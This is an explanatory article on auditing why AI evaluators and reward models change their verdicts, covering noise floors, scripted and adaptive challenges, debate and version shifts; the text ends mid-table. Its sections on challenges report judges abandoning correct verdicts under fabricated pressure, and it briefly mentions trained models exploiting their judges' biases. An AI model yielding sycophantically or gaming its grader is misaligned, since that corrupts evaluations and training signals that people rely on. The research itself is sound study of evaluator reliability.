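# Auditing why AI evaluators and reward models change their verdicts between rounds

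## What does it mean for an AI evaluator to change its verdict?

An AI evaluator is a model, or a group of models, that gives a verdict, such as which of two chatbot answers is better, whether a message breaks a safety policy, or how many points an essay deserves. Developers use evaluators to train and rank other models, and companies use them to moderate content. The same evaluator often gives a different verdict when it grades an item again, when somebody disputes the first verdict, or when its input also includes other evaluators' verdicts. Auditing such a change means finding out what caused it and whether the new verdict deserves more trust than the old one. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2025 and 2026, and some of it comes from models answering factual or multiple-choice questions rather than grading.

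### The kinds of evaluator

A scalar reward model maps a prompt x and a response y to one number, r(x, y), and writes no text. In the design that *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes, the prompt and response pass together through a language model, and one added layer turns the model's internal representation of the last token (a token is a word or part of one) into the score. The training data are preference pairs: two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. A statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, links scores to preferences. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) gives it in this form, with y₁ as the preferred response and y₂ as the rejected one:

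P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the model's weights to minimize the average of −log P over all the pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

Suppose the model scores two answers at 2.0 and 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that people will prefer the first answer about 82% of the time. The pair adds 0.20 to the loss if the label agrees and 1.70 if it favours the other answer. Adding 10 to both scores would change none of these figures, so a single score has no probabilistic meaning, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. Scores can also vary widely between datasets. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, one reward model gave the *rejected* responses in one dataset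 an average score of 12.08 and the *preferred* responses in another an average of −4.23. For an auditor, a changed score is therefore not necessarily a changed verdict. If the first answer falls from 2.0 to 1.2 while the other stays at 0.5, the model still ranks the first answer higher.

A judge is a language model that gives its verdict in text, usually with a written justification called a rationale. *Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, describes judges that score benchmark outputs, classify content in live products and stand in for people in the training of new models. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis uses a language model to check open answers on a test that carries a tenth of the weight in its Intelligence Index, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In October 2026, Arena replaced fixed rules with a judge to decide whether an AI agent's command-line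 calls had failed, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

A judge whose verdicts serve as the training signal for a model is a generative reward model. Developers use these models for tasks that no program can check, such as open-ended writing. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it dropped scalar reward models for such tasks and had the model under training do the grading too, training it in both roles at once. The evaluator therefore changes during the run by design. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) instead uses a generative reward model that compares each response with a fixed reference. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) names Kimi K2 and Qwen3 as further production models with rubric-like criteria somewhere in their training or data pipelines, though developers often document the practice only in part.

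Scalar models are still in use. They need only a single pass through the network, whereas a judge needs more computation the longer the text it writes, a trade-off that *CAMEL* (2026) describes. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* uses a scalar model for its last training stage. The training of GLM-5, another Chinese model, combines fixed rules with outcome reward models, which score finished responses, and generative reward models. *GLM-5* (2026) describes the outcome models as less variable than the generative ones but easier for the trained model to exploit.

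A panel combines the verdicts of several judges, usually by majority vote. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the single judge of its GDPval-AA benchmark with a rotating panel of three, according to *GDPval-AA v2*, a wiki page on systems-analysis.ru. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) averaged the scores that three models, each from a different company, independently gave to diagnostic outputs. Combining verdicts is meant to cancel out the errors of individual models, but this depends on the errors being independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine carried about as much information as 2.2 independent voters.

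### How a verdict gets another round

A round is one pass where each evaluator gives a verdict on the same item, and a flip is a change of verdict from one round to another. The simplest way to add a round is an identical repeat, which uses the same model and the same input. The Meta team ran ten identical repeats per item to get a floor to compare everything else against.

In a second look, the judge gets a request to reconsider but no other judge's output. The request is not entirely neutral, because it adds text to the input, and "please check your verdict" may suggest that the verdict was wrong.

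A challenge disputes the verdict. *Jagged Judges* uses four scripted kinds: mild doubt, a counterargument, a claim of expert authority, and a fabricated report that three independent reviewers disagree. In some runs the challenges continued for ten turns, and in others a second model wrote each new objection based on the conversation so far. Scripted pushback changed 25% to 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge, on items chosen because judges were likely to be unsure of them. An appeal is a challenge from someone with a stake in the result, such as a student who disputes a grade. It may contain a real correction or only a complaint.

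In a debate among judges, the other panel members can also influence a judge's verdict. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, start with a blind round, in which no judge sees another's verdict. In later rounds, every judge receives the task and the earlier responses. The debate stops when all the judges agree or after a set number of rounds, in which case the majority decides. Because the earlier responses contain both votes and arguments, a judge who switches to the majority side could be responding to either.

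*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) uses a courtroom design that partly separates the influence of arguments from the influence of other evaluators' opinions. Some models argue for each answer, a judge model scores the arguments, and a jury of models votes on the anonymised transcript. The jurors work independently and write their own rationales, but the transcript includes the judge's scores, so they still see another evaluator's opinion.

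In the last kind of further round, a new version of the evaluator grades old items. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave the same machine-learning research proposals to older and newer versions of three open models and compared which proposals each version placed in the top 30%. Between versions, 37% of that selection changed for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral. Commercial services can change versions without notice, and *Who Drifted* (2026) warns that the change can then be mistaken for a decline in the system under evaluation.

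### Three senses of "reason"

Suppose a judge prefers answer A in round 1, then prefers answer B in round 2 and writes that B "explains each step". Asking for the reason behind the new verdict is ambiguous.

Someone who asks why an evaluator changed its verdict to B may want the *cause*, which is whatever in the input, the weights or the random sampling made it output B. For example, response B may have come first in the prompt this time. They may instead want a *justification*, a consideration that supports verdict B under the grading criteria. If response B explains each step and the criteria reward that, the justification holds regardless of what happened inside the model. Or they may want the *rationale*, the sentence the evaluator wrote to explain its verdict.

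In an ordinary program that runs tests on code, the cause of a verdict, its justification and the stated rationale coincide. The program rejects the code because test 4 failed, the failure is a good ground for rejection, and the log reports it. A learned model has no such rule to read, because training fits its weights to a large number of examples and nobody writes down the resulting computation as criteria. A scalar reward model returns only a number, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists this opacity among the weaknesses of the type. A judge returns a number or a label plus a rationale. The same survey credits judges with exposing the rationale behind each judgment, which is correct if "rationale" means the text but overstated if it means the cause. The model generates its explanation token by token, like any other text, and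 no step compares the explanation with the computation that produced the verdict. The explanation may also be wrong about the item. A learned model can therefore give an auditor at most a rationale. The auditor has to establish the cause by experiment and check the justification against the item and the criteria.

An evaluator's rationales can vary while its scores barely change. In Zhang and Yang's experiment, one of the Mistral versions, 3.2, wrote a rationale tailored to each proposal but gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Someone who read only the rationales would have missed the problem. When the researchers asked only for a list of defects, the model listed more for flawed proposals than for clean ones, so the fault was not in its reading of the proposals. Rewording the scoring prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the lost spread in scores.

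If a judge writes its rationale before its verdict, the rationale is part of what causes the verdict, so it is worth testing rather than dismissing. But something else may have shaped the rationale. For example, the order of the answers could bias both the rationale and the verdict. A rationale is faithful when it names what actually produced the verdict, and *Jagged Judges* cites earlier work in which models' stated reasoning left out the context that had influenced them.

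### The audit question

An auditor asks why the evaluator gave verdict B in round 2 after giving A in round 1. This question is narrower than why it gave B at all, and easier to answer. A bias towards long answers might explain why B was a possible verdict, but if the bias was equally present in round 1, it cannot explain the change by itself.

It helps to write the recorded verdict in round t as

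v(t) = p(t)[ f(x, c(t); θ(t), ε(t)) ]

Here f is the evaluator and x is the item, which stays fixed. The other terms can vary. They are everything else in the input (c), the evaluator's weights (θ), the random draw when the model samples its text (ε), and the software that extracts a verdict from the output and records it (p). If v(1) is A and v(2) is B, at least one of these four differed. The table splits c into three because a message about an item can carry an opinion, an argument, or neither.

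| Possible answer | What differed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | ε | Two identical runs disagree |
| Changed input | c, with no opinion or argument added | The two answers swap places in the prompt |
| Social signal | c, through somebody else's verdict | "Three reviewers disagree with you" |
| Argument | c, through a point about the item | An objection identifies an error in answer A |
| Changed evaluator | θ, or the membership of a panel | The provider installs a new version |
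| Faulty pipeline | p | The software misreads the judge's output |

The answers can overlap. For example, "Three reviewers disagree, because line 4 is wrong" contains both a social signal and an argument, and only a rerun with one of them removed could show which one mattered.

A parsing failure can easily be mistaken for a change of verdict. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) ran debates between pairs of judges and found that accuracy rose after round 1, by up to 31.7 percentage points when they paired a very small model with a strong one. But when their software could not parse a reply in round 1, it recorded the verdict as A. A readable B in round 2 would then look like a change of mind, though the judge had never chosen A. In later rounds, the software kept the previous verdict when it could not parse a reply, which could hide a real change.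 The researchers had not saved the raw replies, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from debate, and they do not attribute it to deliberation.

### What depends on the answer

Where a reference label exists, a flip towards it is corrective and a flip away from it is corrupting. Both terms describe the direction of the flip, whatever caused it. Noise sometimes changes a wrong verdict to the right one, and a plausible argument can cause a corrupting flip.

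When an unstable judge supplies the scores for training, the model being trained learns from the judge's errors. One stage in *Rufus-Air* trains a search agent on scores from a judge that sometimes scores the same answer differently. The agent makes 16 attempts at each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. A common method also divides each attempt's difference from the average by the spread of scores within the group. Under that method, a single attempt that beats the rest by 0.1 gets the same boost, 3.75, as one that beats them by a full point, so a small inconsistency in grading can count as much as a solved problem. When the developers dropped the division, held-out scores ran from 55.8 to 64.8 during training, compared with 49.7 to 58.7 with it.

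How much this matters in general is disputed. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that this sort of training is robust to erroneous rewards, but it also cites work in which trained models learned to exploit their judges' biases. Both can be true if random errors mostly cancel out over many examples while consistent errors teach the model to exploit them. An auditor who can tell noise from a systematic cause would then know which flips to worry about.

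When an evaluator ranks items, the right repair depends on why its verdicts changed. Zhang and Yang distinguish two cases. If a new judge is uniformly stricter or more lenient, recalibrating the scores is enough, but if it puts the items in a different order, somebody has to grade them again. A judge that gives nearly everything the same score should not be used at all. An auditor cannot distinguish these cases by the average score.

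Appeals are probably the hardest case, because their purpose is to change verdicts that are wrong. In *Jagged Judges*, flips under pressure were far more often corrupting than corrective. If a service let such a judge reconsider whenever a user objected, it would overturn many sound decisions for whoever pressed hardest, but if it ignored objections, it would keep its mistakes. A reversal is justified when the judge changes its verdict because the objection identified an error, rather than because somebody objected. Some items have no accepted right answer to check the verdict against, which is why the Meta team left its political-response tasks out of the count of corrective and corrupting flips.

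## How often do verdicts change when nothing new has been said?

An auditor who finds that 10% of verdicts changed between two rounds needs to know how many would have changed anyway. An evaluator's noise floor is the rate at which it changes its verdicts on identical input. The auditor can attribute only the changes beyond that rate to a challenge or another judge's vote.

### Why a judge at temperature zero can still answer differently

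A language model scores every possible next token. The temperature setting controls how random the choice among them is, and at temperature zero the software always takes the token with the highest score. The same prompt should then produce the same reply every time, but it often does not. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, lists three likely reasons from earlier work on cloud services.

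One possible reason is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect a sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100, but 0.4 + 0.4 + 100 gives 101. Cloud providers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the sums. Another possible reason is that many large models send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, and the choice can depend on the other requests in the batch. The provider may also send the same request to different hardware on different days. Ayyagari could not see inside the service and did not test any of these explanations. For an auditor, all three act like the random draw ε, because the recorded input does not show them.

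Such differences are tiny, and they matter only where two tokens have almost the same score. But one different word early in a rationale can lead to a different argument and then to a different verdict. The verdict itself can also be a near-tie. When a judge must choose between two almost equally good answers, a tiny shift in the scores can reverse its choice.

### From a probability to a flip rate

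Suppose a judge picks A with probability p each time it sees an item. Two independent runs disagree if the first gives A and the second B, or the reverse, so the probability of a flip is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

A judge that gives its usual verdict 90% of the time (p = 0.9) gives different verdicts in 18% of pairs of runs.

| Probability of the usual verdict (p) | Two runs disagree | Ten runs all agree |
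|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 9.5% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 35% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.2% |

The flip rate over many items is the average of 2p(1 − p), so judges that behave very differently can have the same rate. A rate of 5% could mean that p is about 0.97 on every item, or that the judge never changes its verdict on 90% of items and p is 0.5 on the other 10%.

Papers also define flip rates differently. Ayyagari measures the share of run pairs that disagree, which matches the formula. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measures the share of runs that differ from the judge's most common verdict. At p = 0.9, the first measure is 18% and the second is 10%.

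### What repeated runs have found

In Ayyagari's first pilot, two Gemini models each answered 50 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of real user requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared each pair of answers ten times at temperature zero, with identical input. On average, two runs on the same prompt disagreed 6.4% of the time. The judge gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 40 of the prompts. On the other ten prompts, two runs disagreed about a third of the time.

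In the full experiment, four judges compared answers from ten models with a fixed reference answer, using 500 prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark and 805 from AlpacaEval 2. Over ten runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a flip rate of 4.9% on Arena-Hard and 5.3% on AlpacaEval 2, and it changed its verdict at least once on about 13% of the comparisons. The three Claude judges had flip rates from 0.13% (Claude Haiku 4.5 on Arena-Hard) to 9.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AlpacaEval 2). All four judges ran on the same Google cloud platform, and Ayyagari did not turn off caching, which returns a stored reply instead of computing a new one. The true rates may therefore be higher, and caching could explain part of the difference between judges.

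Much of this noise averages out over a whole benchmark, but not in an audit of individual verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro put the same models in its top one, top three and top five in all ten runs, whereas Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard changed in at least 51% of run pairs.

Yagubyan paired two strong answers to each of 29 tasks, so that they should be hard to separate. Two small OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times at the default temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of runs departed from the judge's most common verdict, which implies that between 14% and 24% of run pairs disagreed. Most tasks were fairly stable, with medians of 4% and 6% for the two judges, but each judge exceeded 20% on eight tasks. At temperature zero, the averages fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to small differences in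 computation, but the study also randomised the order of the answers between runs, so order effects could account for some of it.

The same judges also scored each answer alone, from 1 to 10. The two answers' mean scores differed by an average of only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, while a single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way. Yet the judges usually named a winner when they compared the answers directly. Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice can make a weak or non-existent preference look like a firm verdict. This is plausible for the tasks with high flip rates. But where a judge picked the same answer in nearly all 50 runs, the verdicts may reflect a small real difference that the scores didn't show, since both sets of answers averaged above 9 and their scores had little room to differ.

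Newer judges also change their verdicts. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) sent pairs of answers twice to five language-model judges from 2026. On 439 pairs from preference datasets, the judges repeated between 90.7% (Claude Haiku 5.5) and 98.2% (GPT-6.1 Sol) of their verdicts. Qwen3.8-27B changed 8.9% of its verdicts even at temperature zero.

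On a second set of pairs, in which one answer was deliberately less clear and coherent, the same five judges repeated at least 97.4% of their verdicts. Haiku 5.5 changed 9.3% of its verdicts on the first set and 0.8% on the second. The noise floor therefore depends on both the judge and the set of items, so an auditor cannot use one from a published benchmark.

### Testing a flip rate against the floor

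To find out whether a flip rate exceeds the noise floor, an auditor can run round 1 again, unchanged, on the same items. Lukassen and colleagues use this method to test whether irrelevant changes to a prompt affect verdicts. They subtract one rate of change from the other and call the difference the excess:

excess = share of verdicts that change with the altered input − share that change on an identical repeat

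Suppose noise changes 10 verdicts in 100 and the alteration alone would change 20. Noise reverses about 2 of those 20 changes and changes about 8 of the other 80 verdicts. The auditor then sees 18 + 8 = 26 changes, which is an excess of 16 over the 10 expected from noise. If there are only two possible verdicts and noise is equally common on the altered input, the excess can understate the effect of the alteration but cannot overstate it. The auditor can check whether noise is equally common by repeating round 2 as well.

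The raw rate of changed verdicts can mislead about how sensitive a model is to answer order, because some models also change verdicts on an identical repeat. When the two answers swapped places, Qwen3.8-27B changed 14.8% of its verdicts and Clef changed 13.9%. Clef is built on Qwen and is a typed decision model, meaning it returns a probability for each allowed verdict and writes no text. On an identical repeat, Qwen changed 8.9% of its verdicts and Clef changed none. The swap rate therefore exceeds the repeat rate by 14 points for Clef and 6 for Qwen.

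An excess can also arise by luck, so the researchers add a permutation test. If the alteration has no effect, the altered run is another repeat, and it should not matter which of an item's verdicts is labeled "altered". The test shuffles these labels within each item 10,000 times and recalculates the excess each time. The p-value is essentially the share of shuffles with an excess at least as far from zero as the real one. Shuffling within items keeps a few very unstable items from distorting the comparison.

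A statistically significant result can still be too small to matter. Among the typed decision models, 81 of 88 tests showed a significant excess of flips, but only 43 met the researchers' standard for a bias, which requires the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above 5 flips per 100.

To check a single disputed verdict, the auditor has to run the judge on that item several times. According to Ayyagari, if none of five runs gives verdict B, the judge's true rate of giving B could still be as high as about 45%. If none of ten runs gives B, the same formula puts the upper limit at 28%.

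### Harmless changes of presentation

Answer order affects recent judges less than it affected older ones. In experiments by Lukassen and colleagues, swapping the answers added 1 to 6 flips per 100 verdicts for the five judges from 2026, compared with 21 for GPT-4o and 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Swapping still added 8 to 24 flips per 100 for the eight typed decision models, even though every judge's prompt included an instruction to ignore the order. Moving the same text into separate labelled fields changed 0.8% to 10.4% of the typed decision models' verdicts.

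Ayyagari also ran a small test of answer order, on 80 prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5's flip rate between identical runs was 2.86% with the answers in one order and 2.89% with them reversed. The amount of noise was therefore almost the same in both orders, but these rates do not show whether reversing the answers changed individual verdicts. One of the two competing models was also clearly stronger, and earlier work found that order matters most when the answers are nearly tied.

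Rewording the prompt can also change the verdict. Yagubyan wrote two judging prompts with the same meaning and ran each 20 times per item. The majority verdict differed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of those differences may be noise, because when the runs split almost evenly, another 20 runs of the same prompt could produce a different majority.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested models on classifying items rather than grading answers. In two of the tasks, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and each item had labels from 100 people. When the researchers reordered the three options, 87% of the changed verdicts in one dataset and 92% in the other went to whichever of the other two labels had more human support. Arbitrary changes would do so about half the time. The judges mostly moved between readings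 that people also find plausible. The experiment did not separate the effect of the new order from ordinary noise.

If the most common human label is used as the reference, Li and colleagues' figures imply about 699 corrective and 701 corrupting flips in one dataset, and 525 and 549 in the other. Noise alone would produce this near balance. If a judge independently picks A with probability p in each round, a change from A to B and a change from B to A both have probability p(1 − p). A lopsided count therefore suggests a systematic cause.

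This check works only if the auditor counts all the items. Suppose a judge gives the right verdict 90% of the time on every item, and the auditor asks again only about the items it got wrong. About nine in ten of those verdicts will be right the second time, even though the judge has not improved.

### Confidence and flips

Typed decision models report a probability for each verdict, and Lukassen and colleagues found that verdicts with lower probabilities flipped more often. In most of their tests, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. Each 0.1 increase in probability roughly halved the odds of a flip.

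Those tests altered the input, for example by claiming that most people preferred one answer, so the figures do not show how often verdicts change when the input stays the same. Rewriting an answer in an emotional tone or adding an invented citation to the better answer flipped even confident verdicts. The researchers also cite an earlier test of a harmless change, which reversed the order of two answers shown to the typed decision model Jev. The reversal flipped 46% of the verdicts that Jev gave with a probability below 0.6, but only 3 of the 1,293 that it gave with a probability of 0.9 or more.

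The probability a judge reports is different from the p in the formula. Six of the eight typed decision models repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts on the preference pairs, including the close calls. Given the same input, these models produced almost the same probabilities each time, and the verdict is the more probable option. So a judge can give two options nearly equal probabilities and still repeat its verdict every time. If a judge writes text and reports no probabilities, an auditor can estimate p by running the same item repeatedly.

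### What repetition leaves unexplained

A judge can repeat its verdicts perfectly and still be strongly biased. The typed decision model Tev1 repeated every verdict on the preference pairs, but swapping the answers changed 24% of them. Majority voting over repeated runs reduces noise but doesn't remove bias. Yagubyan found that 11 runs were enough, on average, for the majority to match the 50-run majority with 95% probability, but the 50-run majority is only the verdict the judge gives most often, which may itself be biased.

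The same high flip rate can have different causes. Ayyagari notes that a judge may waver because the answers are close, because the prompt is ambiguous, or because its rationale comes out differently each time. Repeating both rounds can help test whether noise caused a recorded flip. If A wins all ten reruns of round 1 and B wins nine of ten reruns of round 2, noise is no longer a credible explanation, but the reruns still do not show which difference between the rounds caused the change.

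## What makes a single judge give way to a challenge?

*Jagged Judges* provides the most direct evidence on how judges respond to challenges, because the Meta team had nine models grade and classify content, then disputed their verdicts.

### Six kinds of pressure

The nine judges were GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of Grok-4.1, one of which reasons before it answers. Three datasets tested whether the judges could recognise unsafe content, a fourth covered toxic language, and a fifth asked whether a person or an AI had written a text. The sixth contained answers to political prompts, which the judges graded separately for hedging and refusal. The judges made each of these seven kinds of judgment on a two-way scale (such as safe or unsafe) and again on a five-point scale, giving 14 tasks.

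On the two-way scale, any change of verdict counts as a flip, but on the five-point scale the score has to move at least two points. A safety judge could therefore move from "mostly safe" (2) to "moderately unsafe" (3) without that counting as a flip. This is one reason flip rates are lower on the five-point scale.

Of the four scripted challenges, only mild doubt included no argument. The expert challenge attributed its argument to a content-safety expert with 15 years of experience, and the three-reviewer challenge included an argument from each reviewer. Other models had written these arguments in advance. A fifth condition mixed the four scripts in random order over ten turns. In the sixth, before writing each objection, the adaptive persuader read the grading instructions and the whole conversation and looked for the weakest point in the judge's reasoning.

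The table shows the average share of verdicts that differed from the first verdict after one challenge and after ten.

| Challenge | Two-way scale, 1 turn | Two-way scale, 10 turns | Five-point scale, 1 turn | Five-point scale, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Expert | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
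| Three reviewers | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| Mixed script | 21.7% | 37.1% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
| Adaptive persuader | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

The expert's title seems to have mattered little. The counterargument and expert challenges used arguments from the same pool, and the title added only about 2 percentage points on the two-way scale after one turn. The claim about three reviewers had a much larger effect. But it came with three arguments instead of one, so the experiment cannot show whether the judges responded to the number of reviewers or to the extra arguments.

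The paper's summary gives higher figures, with the 25% to 71% already mentioned for scripted pushback and 62% to 91% for the adaptive persuader. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest rate among the judging tasks, averaged over the nine judges. The scripted range matches the three-reviewer challenge on the two-way scale after ten turns, where toxicity had the lowest rate and detection of AI-written text the highest. The persuader range counts a verdict as changed if at least one of three persuader models succeeded, whereas the 54.5% and 44.5% in the table seem to be averages over the three.

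These rates are well above the noise floor. When the team repeated the prompt unchanged, added 64 random characters to it or swapped the order of two opposing arguments, the judges changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts on average. A judge with a low noise floor could still give way to challenges. Claude 4.6 Opus changed the fewest verdicts in these tests, at 2%, but gave up almost half of its verdicts across the six kinds of pressure. The reasoning version of Grok-4.1 gave up only 19% under pressure, even though it had the highest noise floor, at 9%.

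The reasoning version of Grok-4.1 and the two Gemini models kept the most verdicts. They were also the only three judges that ran with reasoning switched on, meaning they worked through intermediate steps before answering. The reasoning version of Grok-4.1 kept 81% of its verdicts, while the non-reasoning version kept 65%. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, but the experiment was not designed to test the effect of reasoning, and the two versions may differ in other ways.

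Using borderline items raised the rate at which scripted challenges changed verdicts. When the team repeated one safety task on a random sample, the three-reviewer challenge changed 16.3% of verdicts instead of 29.0%, and the rates for the other scripted challenges fell by 5 to 9 percentage points. The adaptive persuader changed about the same share of verdicts on the random sample (70.3%) as on the borderline items (69.7%).

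The team did not put human graders through the same challenges, so nobody knows whether people would have changed their verdicts less often. The flips seem to be related to human disagreement. On the two-way version of the same safety task, the three-reviewer challenge changed 26.6% of verdicts where the human annotators had been unanimous and 37.0% where they had split. So some of the instability probably comes from the items themselves, but the judges also gave way on many items where the annotators all agreed.

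### Why most flips were corrupting

In the five datasets with reference labels, 56% to 63% of flips under the scripted challenges were corrupting, as were 70% of those under the adaptive persuader. Flips were corrective significantly more often than corrupting in only three of the 60 combinations of dataset, scale and challenge. The team concludes that the judges' tendency to defer outweighs their ability to reassess a verdict accurately.

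Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, seem to have found the opposite. They challenged eight models on multiple-choice questions with arguments that other models had written for a different answer. The models switched to the challenger's answer 45% of the time on average when the original answer was right, and 66% of the time when it was wrong and the challenger's was right.

The two findings are compatible, because the share of corrupting flips depends on how often the judge was right before the challenge. Kim and Khashabi chose their questions so that about half of the original answers were right, so most of the switches were improvements. Suppose a model that is right on 80 of 100 items gives way at the same rates. It will abandon 36 right answers and correct 13 wrong ones, so 73% of its flips will be corrupting and its accuracy will fall from 80% to 57%. At these rates,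 a challenge improves accuracy only if the model starts out right less than about 60% of the time.

A judge with a high corrupting share may therefore still be able to tell good objections from bad ones. To find out, an auditor has to compare the rate at which the judge gives up right verdicts with the rate at which it gives up wrong ones. For a service that lets users dispute verdicts, though, the overall loss of accuracy is still the result that matters.

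The grading scale also affected the direction of the flips. On the two-way scale, most flips were towards the stricter verdict, such as "unsafe" or "toxic", but on the five-point scale most were towards the more lenient one. The Meta team suggests, but did not test, that a score can drift towards leniency in small steps, whereas a two-way verdict has to change all at once.

### Which items are likely to flip

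The team also looked for an easy way to identify which verdicts were likely to flip before anyone challenged them. The best predictor was the size of the majority in a blind round. If all nine judges call a response safe, the verdict is likely to survive a challenge, but a five-to-four verdict is much more likely to flip.

The researchers measured this with Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. They ranked the items in each task by the size of the majority and by how often the verdicts on them flipped under each kind of pressure. All 84 correlations were negative, so larger majorities went with fewer flips. Their average strength was 0.59, compared with 0.42 for consistency over ten identical repeats and 0.37 for consistency when the arguments swapped places. A blind round with nine judges also needs fewer calls than ten repeats of each judge, but an auditor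 with only one judge can still use repeats.

A correlation of 0.59 is good enough to decide which items to send to a human reviewer, but too weak to predict what will happen to a particular verdict. For the hedging task on the five-point scale with the adaptive persuader, the correlation was only −0.01. The size of the majority also does little to explain why an individual judge flipped, since it is the same for every judge on a given item. Nine judges can also agree firmly on a wrong verdict, because language models share many errors.

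### How far should one objection move a verdict?

Disagreement is sometimes a good reason to change a verdict. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, provides a benchmark. Suppose a judge is 80% confident in its verdict, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time gives the opposite one. Out of 100 items judged with that confidence, the judge would be right on 80, and the adviser would wrongly oppose it on 24 of those (30%). The judge would be wrong on the other 20, and the adviser would rightly oppose it on 14 of those (70%). The judge is therefore right in 24 of the 38 cases where the adviser disagrees, so its confidence should fall from 80% to about 63%, and the verdict should stand.

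For two possible verdicts, if c is the judge's confidence and q is the adviser's accuracy, the general formula is

new confidence = c(1 − q) / [c(1 − q) + (1 − c)q]

The result falls below one half only if q is greater than c, so the judge should switch only when the adviser's reliability exceeds the judge's confidence in its verdict. An adviser who is right half the time should not change that confidence. The formula assumes that both numbers are accurate and that the adviser's errors are independent of the judge's.

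The same arithmetic makes switching under the three-reviewer challenge seem more reasonable. If three independent reviewers, each right 70% of the time, all opposed the judge in the example, its confidence should fall to about 0.24 and it should switch. Meta's reviewers were invented, but the judges had no way to check. A judge that switched may have weighed the evidence correctly but mistakenly believed an unsupported claim. But hearing the same opinion from the same reviewers ten times adds no evidence, so flips that appear only after several identical challenges are harder to defend.

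Arguments are harder to fit into the formula than bare opinions. The Meta team had its persuader models write a case for each side of every item, so only the content of a counterargument, not its existence, could be evidence that the verdict was wrong.

*BASIL* (2025) uses the comparison with Bayes' theorem to measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree too readily with its user. It separates sycophantic shifts from reasonable responses to evidence. Its measures do not need reference labels, so the approach could be useful for items that have none, such as Meta's political answers.

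### The effect of seeing its own first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, compared language models with this benchmark. Their figures come from a July 2025 preprint, and a journal version followed in 2026. The questions were factual and did not involve grading. In the main experiment, Google's open model Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city.

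The experiment had two turns. In the first, the model answered, and the researchers calculated its confidence from the scores it gave to the two options. In the second, the prompt described advice from another language model and asked for a final answer. The researchers varied three things:

- The model's first answer was either visible in the prompt or replaced by "xx".
- The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was missing.
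- The prompt gave the adviser's accuracy as a figure between 50% and 100%.

The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could combine these freely. They asked the model each of 2,000 questions in all 36 combinations.

Across all kinds of advice, the model changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it could not. When the advice opposed its first answer, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. When the first answer was visible and the advice agreed or was missing, the model never changed it. The averages imply that the model changed about 12% of its answers when the first answer was hidden and there was no advice, which is the noise floor for this experiment.

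The model might show this bias because it copies the visible answer. To test this, the researchers used an easy task, picking the even number out of two, and sometimes showed the model a wrong answer as its own. It changed 74.5% of those answers, compared with 8.8% when the visible answer was the one it had actually given, so it was still processing the question. The bias also disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model.

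When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved the model's confidence an average of 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' theorem. For the judge in the earlier example, that would mean a fall from 0.80 to about 0.37, enough to reverse the verdict. Agreeing advice moved confidence by close to the right amount, with a ratio of 1.1. The next table shows the confidence level at which the model switched half the time after opposing advice.

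| Adviser's stated accuracy | Where Bayes' theorem puts the switching point | Where the model's switching point was |
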